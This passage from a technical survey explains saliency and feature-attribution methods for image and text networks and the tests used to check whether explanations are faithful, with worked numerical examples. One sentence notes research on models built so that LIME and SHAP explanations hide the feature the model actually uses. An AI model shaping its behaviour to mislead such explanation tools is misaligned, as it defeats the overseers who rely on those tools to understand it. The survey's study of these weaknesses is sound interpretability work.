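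| Input to the ReLU | Backward signal | Plain gradient | Deconvolutional network | Guided backpropagation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 3 | −0.4 | −0.4 | 0 | 0 |
| −1 | 0.6 | 0 | 0.6 | 0 |
| −2 | −0.3 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

A pixel can appear in the map only if at least one path connects it to the output through active units and positive derivatives, as *Automatic Photo Orientation Detection with Convolutional Neural Networks* (2023) explains. Most pixels get a value of zero, and the map often looks like a clean line drawing.

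Springenberg and colleagues acknowledge that the result is not a true gradient. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, show what it can miss with the small network

f(x₁, x₂) = ReLU(ReLU(x₁) − 1 − ReLU(x₂))

At x₁ = 3 and x₂ = 1, the output is 1. Raising x₂ lowers the output by the same amount, so the gradient with respect to x₂ is −1. Guided backpropagation gives x₂ a value of zero because it discards the negative signal. In a real image, this would hide pixels that count against a class.

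The maps also depend little on the class. *Grad-CAM* (Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues, 2016) shows guided maps for "cat" and "dog" computed from one photograph of both animals. The two maps look nearly identical, so they do little to explain why the network would choose one class over the other.

### SmoothGrad

Smilkov, Thorat and colleagues (2017) suggest in *SmoothGrad* that plain gradient maps look noisy because the gradient changes rapidly. They gradually altered an image of a gazelle by an amount too small for a person to see. The network classified every version correctly, but the derivatives for a single pixel fluctuated strongly.

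SmoothGrad adds random noise to the image, computes a map, and averages the maps from n noisy copies:

M̂(x) = (1/n) Σ M(x + noise)

If the score for a single pixel x is x + 0.1 sin(50x), the sine term never changes the score by more than 0.1, but the gradient, 1 + 5 cos(50x), swings between −4 and 6. When normally distributed noise with a standard deviation of 0.1 is added to x, the average gradient is almost exactly 1, the slope of the underlying trend. An estimate from 50 noisy copies would still typically be off by about 0.5.

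Smilkov and colleagues recommend noise of 10% to 20% of the range of pixel values and saw little improvement beyond 50 noisy copies. They inspected 200 images by eye and found the smoothed maps more coherent than those from the plain gradient or integrated gradients. They concede that the scattered dots in a plain map might faithfully describe what the network does. A smoothed map describes something slightly different, the network's average behaviour on noisy versions of the image.

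Adding noise during training also made the maps sharper. However, this produces a different network, so its maps don't explain the original one.

### Gradient times input

In a linear model, the contribution of a feature is its weight times its value. Gradient times input applies the same rule to a network:

Mᵢ = xᵢ × ∂S_c/∂xᵢ

The product of the gradient and the image keeps its sign and tends to look sharper than the gradient alone. Smilkov and colleagues caution that the sharpness may come from the image. The product can show an edge where the image changes from black to white, even if the gradient has no edge there.

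A pixel with a value of zero never appears in the map. If zero stands for black, the map can't highlight a black ball on a white background. If a programmer instead stores black as 1 and white as 0, and adjusts the first layer to match, the classifier's outputs stay the same, but the map can now highlight the ball and not the background.

### Saturation and integrated gradients

Sundararajan and colleagues illustrate another problem with the function

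f(x) = 1 − max(0, 1 − x)

The output rises from 0 to 1 as x goes from 0 to 1, then stays at 1. At x = 2 the gradient is 0, and so is gradient times input, although the output would be 0 without x. This problem, called saturation, may also occur in a network that already gives "fireboat" a probability near 1, because slightly more evidence no longer raises its output. SmoothGrad helps very little at x = 2. With noise of 20% of the range from 0 to 2, the average gradient is only 0.006.

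Integrated gradients starts from a baseline x′, such as a black image, and moves in a straight line to the actual image x. It averages the gradient along the way and multiplies the average by the change in the pixel:

IGᵢ = (xᵢ − xᵢ′) × ∫₀¹ ∂F(x′ + α(x − x′))/∂xᵢ dα

In the example, the line runs from 0 to 2. The gradient is 1 on the first half and 0 on the second, so its average is 0.5. Multiplying this by the input's change of 2 gives 1, which is the whole change in the output.

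The values always add up to F(x) − F(x′), a property called completeness. In practice, a program replaces the integral with a sum over steps. Sundararajan and colleagues found that 20 to 300 steps usually brought the total within 5% of the correct value, and they recommend checking the total each time. In the example, 20 steps give 0.9 and 100 steps give 0.98, because one step falls exactly where the slope changes.

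The answer depends on the baseline:

| Baseline | Output at the baseline | Integrated gradient at x = 2 |
|---|---|---|
| −1 | −1 | 2 |
| 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 1 | 1 | 0 |

Each row correctly explains the difference from its own baseline. Sundararajan and colleagues recommend a baseline with a score near zero that contains no signal, such as a black image or random noise. They include the no-signal condition because someone could imperceptibly alter a picture of a microscope until its score for "elephant" was zero. If that picture were the baseline, the attributions would partly describe the altered microscope.

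These conditions don't determine which baseline to use. Suppose a classifier detects a dark ball on a bright background using the score x₂ − x₁, where x₁ is the brightness of a pixel in the ball and x₂ is the brightness of a pixel in the background. For a black ball on a white background, x₁ = 0 and x₂ = 1. All three baselines below are plain images with a score of zero.

| Baseline | Ball pixel | Background pixel |
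|---|---|---|
| Black | 0 | 1 |
| Mid-grey | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| White | 1 | 0 |

With a black baseline, the map would suggest that the ball has no effect on the network's score, and with a white one, that only the ball affects it, although both pixels matter equally. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* lists other options, including a blurred copy of the image and an average over baselines drawn from the training data. Averaging avoids relying on one colour, but the user must still choose which images to average over, as with SHAP's background data.

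The straight-line path is also a choice. Any path on which each pixel moves from its baseline value to its actual value without reversing direction gives attributions with the correct total. Sundararajan and colleagues prove that the straight line is the only single path that always treats interchangeable features equally. Averaging over several paths can also do this, as Shapley values do. For the function min(x₁, x₂), with a baseline of zeros and inputs of 1 and 3, integrated gradients gives all the credit to x₁, while Shapley values give each input half. The researchers call the choice between these results "somewhat subjective".

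They also applied the method to a network that grades diabetic eye disease. The largest attributions fell on lesions in the retina, and were positive around the edges and negative inside. They concluded that the network focuses on the boundaries of lesions. This is plausible, but whether an attribution is positive or negative may depend on the black baseline. Changing the inside of a lesion would test the conclusion more directly.

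### Grad-CAM

Grad-CAM explains a class score using the feature maps of a late convolutional layer instead of the pixels. Selvaraju and colleagues chose the last convolutional layer because its units respond to meaningful patterns, such as parts of objects, and it still records where those patterns are in the image. The fully connected layers after it lose these locations.

Let Aᵏ be feature map k. The method first averages the gradient of the class score over all Z positions in that map:

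αₖ = (1/Z) Σ ∂S_c/∂Aᵏᵢⱼ

It then uses these averages as weights, adds up the feature maps and replaces negative results with zero:

L = ReLU(Σ αₖ Aᵏ)

The table works this through for two feature maps with four positions each.

| Position | Map 1: value | Map 1: gradient | Map 2: value | Map 2: gradient | Weighted sum | Grad-CAM |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top left | 4 | 0 | 0 | −0.2 | 2.0 | 2.0 |
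| Top right | 1 | 1.2 | 5 | −0.6 | −1.5 | 0 |
| Bottom left | 2 | 0.6 | 1 | −0.4 | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| Bottom right | 0 | 0.2 | 2 | −0.4 | −0.8 | 0 |

The average gradient is 0.5 for map 1 and −0.4 for map 2. At the bottom left, the weighted sum is therefore 0.5 × 2 − 0.4 × 1 = 0.6.

The final clipping removes regions that count against the class. Selvaraju and colleagues clip the map because they want only positive evidence, and they report that unclipped maps sometimes highlight more than the desired class. But after clipping, a viewer can no longer distinguish the top right, which counts strongly against the class, from a region that has no effect.

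The averaging can also mislead. The top left is the brightest position although map 1 has a gradient of zero there, so a small change to the map's value would not affect the score. A later variant, LayerCAM, weights each position by its own gradient and ignores negative gradients. It would give the top left 0 and the top right and bottom left 1.2 each.

A Grad-CAM map has only as many cells as the layer it comes from, which is 14 × 14 in the networks that Selvaraju and colleagues used. In a 224 × 224 pixel image, each cell covers 256 pixels, and interpolation turns the cells into smooth blobs. A blob can show that the network's evidence for "tiger cat" lies on the cat, but not whether the stripes or the ears matter. Guided Grad-CAM adds detail by multiplying the enlarged map by the guided backpropagation map. The result is sharp and specific to the class, but it leaves out anything that either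 method leaves out.

Grad-CAM locates objects better than the plain gradient. On one network, boxes drawn from Grad-CAM had an error of 56.5% for the top predicted class, compared with 61.1% for the gradient. This comparison tests whether the bright region lies on the object, which is desirable only if the network relies on the object rather than its surroundings.

### Layer-wise relevance propagation

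Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) distributes the output itself, not its gradient. Bach, Binder and colleagues (2015), in *On Pixel-Wise Explanations for Non-Linear Classifier Decisions by Layer-Wise Relevance Propagation*, begin by giving the output unit a relevance equal to the class score. Each unit then passes its relevance down to the units that feed it, in proportion to what they contributed:

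Rᵢ = Σₖ [aᵢwᵢₖ / Σₕ aₕwₕₖ] × Rₖ

Here aᵢ is the output of unit i and wᵢₖ is its weight in unit k of the layer above. The total relevance stays the same from layer to layer, so the pixels' relevance values add up to the class score. Positive values are evidence for the class and negative values are evidence against it.

Keeping the total constant doesn't guarantee a sensible explanation. Suppose two inputs contribute 3 and −1 to a score of 2. A rule that divides the score in proportion to the absolute values of the contributions would give them 1.5 and 0.5. These still add up to 2, but the second input now appears to support the class. Bach and colleagues therefore also want each input's sign to show whether it is evidence for or against the class. They describe LRP as a set of constraints that many rules can satisfy.

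The basic rule fails when the contributions cancel out, because it then divides by zero. The ε-rule adds a small number ε to the size of the denominator, which absorbs some relevance. The αβ-rule distributes positive and negative contributions separately, with weights α and β. According to *Interpreting the Predictions of Complex ML Models by Layer-wise Relevance Propagation* (2016), setting α − β = 1 keeps the total constant. For the same two contributions, the rules give:

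| Rule | First input (3) | Second input (−1) | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Basic | 3 | −1 | 2 |
| ε = 1 | 2 | −0.67 | 1.33 |
| α = 1, β = 0 | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| α = 2, β = 1 | 4 | −2 | 2 |

The choice of rule therefore determines how much negative evidence the saliency map shows, and practice varies widely. *Ground Truth Evaluation of Neural Network Explanations with CLEVR-XAI* (2020) sets ε to 0.001, while *Resolving challenges in deep learning-based analyses of histopathological images using explanation methods* sets it to 1 for the top layer and uses the αβ-rule for the convolutional layers. *Explaining and Interpreting LSTMs* (2019) reports that combining rules across layers in this way works well for image networks.

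*Local Additive Feature Attribution* points out that LRP with the ε-rule gives the same result as gradient times input if the network uses only ReLUs and adds no constants. So in such a network, black pixels with a value of zero receive no relevance.

### Which methods depend on the internal layers

Occlusion needs only the network's outputs. The plain gradient, SmoothGrad, gradient times input and integrated gradients normally need access to the network's internals for the backward pass, but their results depend only on how the outputs vary with the inputs. Someone without that access could estimate a gradient by slightly changing one colour value at a time, although this would take about 150,000 runs of the network for a 224 × 224 image.

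Guided backpropagation, Grad-CAM and LRP use quantities from inside the network. Two networks that return the same output for every possible image can therefore have different explanations. Sundararajan and colleagues compare the earlier network f with a second one:

g(x₁, x₂) = ReLU(ReLU(x₁ − 1) − ReLU(x₂))

The two networks subtract the 1 at different stages but always return the same output. The table gives the attributions at x₁ = 3 and x₂ = 1, with a baseline of zeros for integrated gradients and the basic rule for LRP.

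| Network | Integrated gradients: x₁ | Integrated gradients: x₂ | LRP: x₁ | LRP: x₂ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| f | 1.5 | −0.5 | 1.5 | −0.5 |
| g | 1.5 | −0.5 | 2 | −1 |

Sundararajan and colleagues require attributions to be the same for equivalent networks, which they call implementation invariance. *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method* (2023) notes that SmoothGrad and SHAP also satisfy this condition, while LRP and DeepLIFT don't. The condition is suitable for studying how inputs affect outputs, but not for finding out which steps the network took.

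### How display choices change the picture

Every method produces a grid of numbers, and a program must turn these into colours. Smilkov and colleagues found that this step can strongly affect the impression a map gives.

Taking absolute values removes the difference between evidence for and against a class. This can be useful in photographs, where the sign may depend only on whether the object is lighter or darker than its background. The sign is informative in a data set of handwritten digits that are always white on black. Each pixel's values for the three colour channels also have to be combined into one number. A pixel with values of 3, −2 and −1 would be bright in a map that uses the largest absolute value, which is 3, but blank in a map that uses the sum, which is 0.

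The colour scale matters because a few pixels often have extreme values. Suppose one pixel in a thousand has a value of 100 and the others lie between 0 and 5. On a linear scale, the others reach at most 5% of full brightness, and the map looks almost black. Smilkov and colleagues cap values at the 99th percentile, which makes the other pixels visible but hides how much the extreme ones stand out.

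Programs often rescale each map so that its largest value gets the strongest colour. The map for a very weak prediction can then look as intense as the map for a confident one, so readers can't tell from two maps which image had more evidence.

Colours have no fixed meaning in saliency maps. In the histopathology study, red marks regions that support the class and blue marks regions that contradict it. Selvaraju and colleagues use red for a high score in their Grad-CAM pictures, but blue for evidence for the class in the occlusion maps in the same figure. A viewer who doesn't read the caption could mistake the most important region for the least important.

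Overlays help the viewer see which object a bright region covers, but they also add detail that the map doesn't contain. Sundararajan and colleagues display some results by scaling the pixels of the original photograph by their attributions, so the eyes and outline of a face in such a picture come partly from the photograph. The smooth edge of a Grad-CAM blob comes from interpolation, not from the network. Showing the unprocessed map beside the overlay would make both effects visible.

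### Vision transformers

A vision transformer cuts an image into patches, for example 196 patches of 16 × 16 pixels, and represents each one as a list of numbers called a token. An extra class token often collects the information for the final prediction. In each layer, a step called attention gives every token a weighted average of information from all the tokens, with positive weights that add up to 1.

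Occlusion and the gradient methods work on a vision transformer without change. For Grad-CAM, the user can arrange the patch tokens in a 14 × 14 grid and treat them as feature maps. A transformer can also run with some patches left out, so occlusion doesn't need a grey square, but the network may not have been trained on incomplete images.

An attention map shows how much weight the class token gives to each patch. It is easy to produce because the network has already computed the weights. However, by the last layer, each patch's token also contains information from other patches. Suppose the class token gives patch A's token a weight of 0.6 and patch B's a weight of 0.4. If A's token took 90% of its content from B in the previous layer, while B's token kept its own content, then patch A supplies only 0.6 × 0.1 = 0.06 of the final content and patch B supplies 0.94.

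Attention rollout makes this correction by multiplying the weights of successive layers. It also accounts for skip connections, which carry each token's content past the attention step. But neither an attention map nor rollout depends on the class, so an image of a cat and a dog gets the same map for either class. Some newer methods therefore combine attention with the gradient of a class score.

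Attention weights also ignore what the tokens contain. If aⱼ is the weight of token j and vⱼ is the information it supplies, the output of the attention step is

o = Σ aⱼvⱼ

If two tokens have attention weights of 0.75 and 0.25 and values of 2 and −2, the output is 1.5 − 0.5 = 1. An attention map shows both tokens as positive because it displays only the weights. Relevance propagation can treat the weights as constants and split a relevance of 1 into 1.5 and −0.5, which shows that the second token lowered the output.

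Treating the weights as constants leaves out part of the explanation, because the network computes them from the image too. A patch might have no useful content but increase the weight on another patch that does. An alternative rule divides the relevance between weights and values. With an equal split, the two values would receive 0.75 and −0.25, and the other 0.5 would continue back through the calculation of the weights. Both rules keep the total constant, so that requirement doesn't determine which to use. *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, published in 2026, lists five choices that define an attribution: the propagation rule, the reference, the path, the way of altering inputs and the meaning of an absent feature. It proposes that researchers report these choices with every map.

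### Text

The same methods can colour the words of a text. The program scores each word by adding up the attributions of all the numbers in its embedding. For integrated gradients, Sundararajan and colleagues use an all-zero embedding as the baseline. No word has this embedding, but they argue that it works because training tends to give unimportant words small embeddings.

They applied this to a network that predicts what kind of answer a question requires. The attributions showed that the network treated "how many" as a sign of a numeric answer, as expected. It also treated "charles" as a sign of a yes-or-no question, a coincidence in the training data that the network's developers would want to remove.

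LRP also works on text. *What is relevant in a text document?* uses it to mark words that count for or against a topic. Such classifiers have a fixed list of classes, but a language model chooses each token from its whole vocabulary, so every token of a response needs its own map.

Sundararajan and colleagues did this for a translation system. When it translated "good morning ladies and gentlemen" into German, they attributed "Morgen" mostly to "morning" and "und" mostly to "and". The system also used attention, but they advise against reading attention weights as attributions, because an input word can influence the output in other ways, such as through the network's memory.

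The translation system needed 100 to 1,000 steps for each output token because it was highly non-linear. At 100 steps, explaining a 200-token response would take 20,000 gradient calculations. A user can instead compute a single map for the log-probability of the whole response, but this can hide a word that made one part more likely and another less likely.

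## Tests of whether an explanation follows the model

Two saliency maps of the same prediction can highlight different pixels, and we can't tell from the pictures which one matches what the network does. Usually there is no known right answer to compare them with. Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2018) point out in *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks* that if we knew which inputs mattered to a model, we wouldn't need a method to estimate them. Researchers therefore test explanations indirectly, by scrambling the model, deleting the features that an explanation ranks highest, or building a model whose important features they know in advance.

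The fact that an explanation looks sensible is not evidence that it follows the model. *Beware of "Explanations" of AI* (Martens, Shmueli and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a credit decision explained by "employment stability" when the model doesn't use that feature. An applicant might well believe it, because stable employment is a good reason to lend. *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues, 2018) found the same problem with images when it compared saliency maps with the output of an edge detector, a simple program that marks sharp changes in brightness. Some of the pictures were strikingly similar. The outline of a bird looks like a good explanation for the label "bird", but an edge detector can draw it with no access to the network.

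### Randomising the weights or the labels

Adebayo and colleagues proposed replacing a network's learned weights with random numbers and recomputing its saliency map. If the map hardly changes, it can't have shown what the network had learned. They randomised the image classifier Inception v3 in 17 steps, from the output layer down to the first layer, and computed new maps after each step. They also tested smaller networks that classify digits and items of clothing.

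Another test used a new network, trained on shuffled labels until its answers matched those labels for more than 95% of the training images. It could do this only by memorising the label of each image, and it did no better than chance on new images. Its maps should therefore differ from those of a network trained on the true labels.

The plain gradient and Grad-CAM passed both tests. Guided backpropagation and Guided Grad-CAM failed. Their maps stayed almost the same however many layers were random. Guided backpropagation's maps did change with the shuffled labels, but they still marked most of each digit as evidence for the class. Adebayo and colleagues cite a theoretical analysis by Nie and others, which found that guided backpropagation partly reconstructs the input image.

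The results for integrated gradients and gradient times input depend on how one compares the maps. Take an image of four pixels and a linear classifier:

| | Pixel 1 | Pixel 2 | Pixel 3 | Pixel 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brightness | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Trained weights | 0.5 | −0.2 | 0.8 | −0.6 |
| Random weights | −0.3 | 0.7 | −0.4 | 0.9 |
| Gradient times input, trained | 0 | 0 | 0.8 | −0.6 |
| Gradient times input, random | 0 | 0 | −0.4 | 0.9 |

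Without the signs, both maps show the same two bright pixels, because the image determines which values are zero, but the maps conflict once the signs are included. Adebayo and colleagues saw the same pattern in Inception. A bird's outline remained visible after they randomised several blocks of layers. The maps stayed correlated when the signs were ignored, but with the signs included, the correlation fell to zero almost as soon as the top layers were random.

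### Noise and unchanged layers

Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022), in *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks*, agree that an explanation should depend on the model's weights, but object to using the randomisation test to rank methods. One of the test's similarity measures, SSIM, multiplies several terms, one of which depends on the covariance between two maps. If an explanation is just random noise, the maps before and after randomisation have a covariance of about zero, so they count as very different. Noise therefore gets an excellent score despite containing no information about the network. Gradients in ReLU networks resemble noise, which may partly explain why they did well on the test.

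Their other objection is that randomising the top layers leaves the lower layers intact. If the lower layers don't respond to the plain surface of a lake, the later layers can't either, whether they are trained or random, so a faithful map should leave the lake dark in both cases. In a ResNet, skip connections also carry information past each layer, so the class scores before and after randomising a layer can remain clearly correlated, and the maps should then be somewhat similar too.

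Binder and colleagues also ran an occlusion test, in which they replaced regions of the image with a blurred copy and measured the effect on the output. Guided backpropagation and several versions of layer-wise relevance propagation clearly did better than the plain gradient, gradient times input and integrated gradients. Guided backpropagation had done worse than all three in the randomisation test, so the two tests support opposite choices of method.

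Hedström, Weber and colleagues (2024), in *A Fresh Look at Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, tried to fix the randomisation test. One version averages each map over 50 noisy copies of the image before comparing maps. This made gradient methods look worse and slightly narrowed the gap in SSIM between the best and worst methods, from about 0.38 to 0.34 on one network and from 0.50 to 0.46 on another.

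The other version doesn't compare maps pixel by pixel. It measures the entropy ξ of the values in a map, which is low if most pixels have similar values and high if the values are spread widely. The score is the relative increase after all the weights have been randomised:

q = (ξ_random − ξ_trained) / ξ_trained

If the entropy rises from 2.0 to 2.5, the score is 0.25. Pure noise has high entropy both before and after randomisation, so it now scores about zero. Hedström and colleagues applied this version to ten methods on four combinations of network and data. No method was consistently best, and none produced maps as disordered as random maps, even when all the weights were random. The randomisation test is thus good evidence against a method that returns the same map for any weights, but it helps little in choosing among the rest.

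### Tasks with a known answer

In ordinary pictures of digits, a trained network should use the digit, but a random network's map may highlight it too because there is no other object. Yona and Greenfeld (2021), in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, argue that some methods failed the randomisation test for this reason. They designed tasks in which the correct map is known and should differ from a random network's map.

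In one test, each input combined two small photographs, such as an espresso and a baboon. The label always came from the photograph whose class belonged to a fixed group of five, including "espresso", so a network could ignore the other photograph. The trained network reached about 77% accuracy. In the examples shown, guided backpropagation highlighted only the espresso for the trained network, but both photographs for an untrained one. In another test, the images contained a digit and sometimes a shape. One network learned to name the digit and another to identify the shape, and the maps highlighted the object relevant to each network's task.

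These examples refute the claim that guided backpropagation is always independent of what the network learned. They don't show that it is reliable on ordinary photographs, where its maps barely changed when the weights were changed. Yona and Greenfeld judged the maps by eye, and compared only guided backpropagation and the plain gradient.

A related test uses a shortcut planted in the training data, as Ribeiro and colleagues did with artificial words when they tested LIME. With images, a researcher could shuffle the labels and then stamp a small mark on every image in one class. Any network that beats chance must be using the mark, because nothing else predicts the label.

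The mark should be the only thing in the picture that predicts the label. If the original labels stay in place, a network could use both the mark and the object, and the researcher no longer knows how much it relies on each. A mark in a corner is also easy to find, so a method that finds it may still fail when a network relies on something spread over the whole picture, such as its tint.

These tests assume that nobody designed the model to mislead the explanation method. Galinkin (2022) notes in *Robustness and Usefulness in AI Explanation Methods* that this assumption may not hold. Researchers have built models whose LIME and SHAP explanations hid the feature the models used.

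### Deleting features

Deletion tests, such as the one Bley and colleagues ran on k-NN, work for any classifier. They remove the features ranked most important by the explanation first, and the output should fall quickly if the ranking is right. An insertion test starts with all the features removed and adds them back in the same order, so the output should rise quickly.

For text, researchers often remove only the few highest-ranked words. Comprehensiveness is the drop in the output when those words are removed, and should be large. Sufficiency is the drop when only those words are kept, and should be small. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* says such measures are not equivalent. For example, the earlier classifier returns 0.9 for "atheism" if a post contains either of two header words. If a post contains both, an explanation might rank one of them highest. Removing that word leaves the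 output at 0.9, so the explanation gets the worst possible score for comprehensiveness. Keeping only that word also leaves the output at 0.9, so the explanation gets a perfect score for sufficiency.

A third measure is completeness, which is whether the attributions add up to the difference between the model's output for the input and its output for the baseline. SHAP and integrated gradients pass automatically, apart from numerical error. However, a method that assigned the whole difference to one arbitrary feature, such as a comma in a text, would also pass, so completeness alone doesn't show that an explanation follows the model.

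The main problem with deletion is that the altered inputs may be unlike anything in the training data. Hooker and colleagues replaced a random 90% of the pixels in each ImageNet photograph with the average colour. The accuracy of a network trained on normal photographs fell from 76.7% to 0.5%, but networks trained from scratch on photographs altered in the same way reached 63.5%. The remaining pixels therefore still contained most of the information needed to classify the images, and the first network's accuracy fell mostly because the altered photographs were unlike those it was trained on.

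### Removing and retraining

Hooker and colleagues proposed removing the pixels an explanation ranks highest from every training and test image, training new networks on the modified images, and measuring their accuracy. They call this ROAR, for "remove and retrain". A larger drop in accuracy means a better explanation.

"A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks" first tried removing features and retraining the model on artificial data with 16 features, only four of which were informative. It removed features in the order given by the worst possible ranking, which put the four informative ones last. Without retraining, accuracy soon fell, so the ranking looked good. With retraining, accuracy didn't fall until all 12 uninformative features were gone.

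In the main experiment, five networks were trained for each combination of method, data set and level of removal. The table shows their average accuracy (in %) after the 90% of pixels ranked highest were removed. Birdsnap contains photographs of birds, and Food 101 contains photographs of dishes.

| Ranking of pixels | ImageNet | Birdsnap | Food 101 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing removed | 76.7 | 66.7 | 84.5 |
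| Random | 63.5 | 38.1 | 68.4 |
| Edge detector | 65.9 | 44.3 | 69.6 |
| Gradient | 66.8 | 56.1 | 78.4 |
| Integrated gradients | 68.2 | 60.3 | 80.9 |
| Guided backpropagation | 70.4 | 59.8 | 75.7 |
| SmoothGrad-Squared | 11.1 | 12.4 | 8.3 |
| VarGrad | 10.4 | 9.2 | 15.7 |

Removing pixels at random lowered accuracy more than removing those ranked highest by the gradient, integrated gradients or guided backpropagation. Ordinary SmoothGrad did even worse on Birdsnap, where accuracy after removal was 65.0%, almost the same as with complete images. SmoothGrad-Squared and VarGrad, which in the table are applied to the plain gradient, did far better. Like SmoothGrad, both compute maps for noisy copies of an image, but SmoothGrad-Squared averages the squared values and VarGrad takes the variance of the values.

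Hooker and colleagues write that the three basic methods did worse than random removal at every level tested. In their full results, however, guided backpropagation did slightly better than random on all three data sets when 10% of the pixels were removed. Part of the poor result comes from how the experiment ranked pixels. It ordered attributions from highest to lowest, which put strongly negative pixels last, as if they were the least important. Squaring the values first made all three methods slightly better than random, and improved guided backpropagation by 8.4 percentage points at 90% removal.

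Retraining solves one problem, but it means the test no longer runs the model being explained. If a classifier uses only one of two equivalent header words, a faithful explanation highlights that word. After that word is removed, a new classifier can learn to use the other one without losing accuracy, so the faithful explanation gets a bad score. Hooker and colleagues acknowledge that redundant features can delay the drop in accuracy, and recommend testing at several levels of removal. ROAR measures which features in the data are informative, and these may not be the features the original model used.

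Rong, Leemann and colleagues (2022), in *A Consistent and Efficient Evaluation Strategy for Attribution Methods*, found that the shape of the removed area can also reveal the class. For example, if a classifier must tell whether an object is on the left or the right of an image, a perfect explanation marks the object. If the marked pixels are filled with grey, a new classifier trained on the altered images can reach 100% accuracy by checking which side is grey, so the perfect explanation appears worthless.

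They describe this with mutual information, which measures in bits how much one thing reveals about another:

I(x′; C) = I(C; x′ | M) + I(C; M) − I(C; M | x′)

Here x′ is the altered image, C is the class and M is the mask, the record of which pixels were removed. The left side determines how accurate the new classifier can be. On the right, the first term is the information in the remaining pixels, the second is the information in the mask, and the third is the information the mask would add once the altered image is known. With a grey patch, the sum is 0 + 1 − 0 = 1 bit, enough to tell the two classes apart. If the filling hid the patch completely, the sum would be 0 + 1 − 1 = 0 bits, and accuracy would fall to chance.

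In their test, ROAD ("remove and debias"), Rong and colleagues therefore fill the gaps left by removed pixels with noisy estimates based on neighbouring pixels. Earlier tests often ranked explanation methods differently depending on whether they removed the most or the least important pixels first. ROAD's rankings were more consistent. Rong and colleagues also found that retraining the classifier made little difference once the gaps were well hidden, so ROAD doesn't retrain, which saves up to 99% of the computation.

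Both ROAR and ROAD tend to favour blurry maps. In a ROAR experiment on small photographs, *Fine-Grained Neural Network Explanation by Identifying Input Features with Predictive Information* (2021) found that removing up to 70% of the pixels chosen by Deep SHAP, integrated gradients or guided backpropagation did not reduce accuracy. Grad-CAM did much better. The researchers suspected that its smooth blobs helped, and when they blurred the maps from their own method, that method's score rose to about the same level as Grad-CAM's. *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain* (2023) reports that the bias is persistent in both tests. A likely reason is that a network can predict an isolated missing pixel from its neighbours, but not the middle of a large missing patch. A blurred map can therefore score better without being any closer to what the original network used.

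### How much the methods disagree

*The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning* (Krishna, Han and colleagues, 2022) compared six methods' explanations of the same predictions, using tables, news texts and photographs. The methods were LIME, Kernel SHAP, the plain gradient, gradient times input, SmoothGrad and integrated gradients.

Feature agreement is the share of top features that two explanations have in common. If LIME ranks "free", "winner" and "prize" highest in a message, while SHAP ranks "winner", "free" and "claim" highest, feature agreement is 2/3. Rank agreement, which requires the same feature in the same position, is 0. Other measures require the same sign or compare the order of all the features.

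The explanations often differed in which features they ranked highest, in the order of those features and in their signs. On photographs, LIME and Kernel SHAP agreed closely, but the gradient methods agreed much less. These two scored superpixels and the gradient methods scored single pixels, so the comparison partly reflects the size of the units. Most of the 25 data scientists interviewed had met such disagreements in their own work.

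Some of the disagreement between the methods comes from sampling noise in LIME and SHAP. The rest would remain with any number of samples, because the methods calculate different quantities.

### Different neighbourhoods

Han, Srinivas and Lakkaraju (2022) show in *Which Explanation Should I Choose?* that eight methods, including all six above, fit a linear model to the classifier. Their explanations differ because the methods use different neighbourhoods (the set of altered inputs over which the fit must be good) and measure the error differently. LIME and Kernel SHAP match the classifier's outputs, while gradient methods match its slopes.

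The differences are easy to calculate for a classifier with the output f(x) = x³, with input x = 1 and baseline 0.

| Method | Neighbourhood | Slope |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient | points extremely close to 1 | 3 |
| SmoothGrad, noise 0.5 | normally distributed points around 1 | 3.75 |
| SmoothGrad, noise 1 | the same, spread more widely | 6 |
| Integrated gradients | points spread evenly from 0 to 1 | 1 |
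| Occlusion | only the points 0 and 1 | 1 |

The gradient best predicts the effect of a small change. Raising x from 1 to 1.1 raises the output by 0.33, and a slope of 3 predicts 0.30. Integrated gradients and occlusion give the exact effect of removing x altogether, while the gradient gives a value three times too large.

SmoothGrad would give the same slopes as a version of LIME that adds normally distributed noise to the features. For example, if the model's output is (1 + ε)³ for noise ε of variance σ², the slope of a regression line through the outputs is the covariance of ε and the output divided by σ², or 3 + 3σ². SmoothGrad averages the derivative, 3(1 + ε)², which also gives 3 + 3σ². Galinkin cites a proof by Agarwal and others that the two methods agree on average in general. The proof requires both methods to use the same noise, so it doesn't support his broader conclusion that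 the choice between perturbations and gradients doesn't matter on average. Standard LIME uses a different neighbourhood because it switches words or superpixels on and off. Galinkin also notes that methods based on perturbations have given less consistent explanations when inputs change slightly.

Han and colleagues prove that no method can be best for every neighbourhood. If the classifier curves, a line that fits well in one region must fit badly in another. They recommend choosing the neighbourhood to suit the question. They also propose that, at minimum, an explanation should recover the classifier when the classifier is itself a linear model. Standard LIME for tabular data doesn't always do this, because sorting feature values into bins can give two equally important features very different coefficients.

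### An impossibility theorem

Choosing a neighbourhood doesn't help if the method's results can't answer the question. Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2024), in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, prove that this happens with methods that are both complete and linear, such as SHAP and integrated gradients. (Linearity is the same requirement as additivity in Shapley's conditions.)

The three models below, each with one feature, x, show why. Each model's output follows straight lines between the listed values. The baseline is x = 0, the case is x = 2, and we want to know whether raising x to 3 would raise the output.

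| Model | x = 0 | x = 1 | x = 2 | x = 3 | Attribution at x = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rising | 0 | 0.5 | 1 | 1.5 | 1 |
| Flat | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Falling | 0 | 2 | 1 | 0 | 1 |

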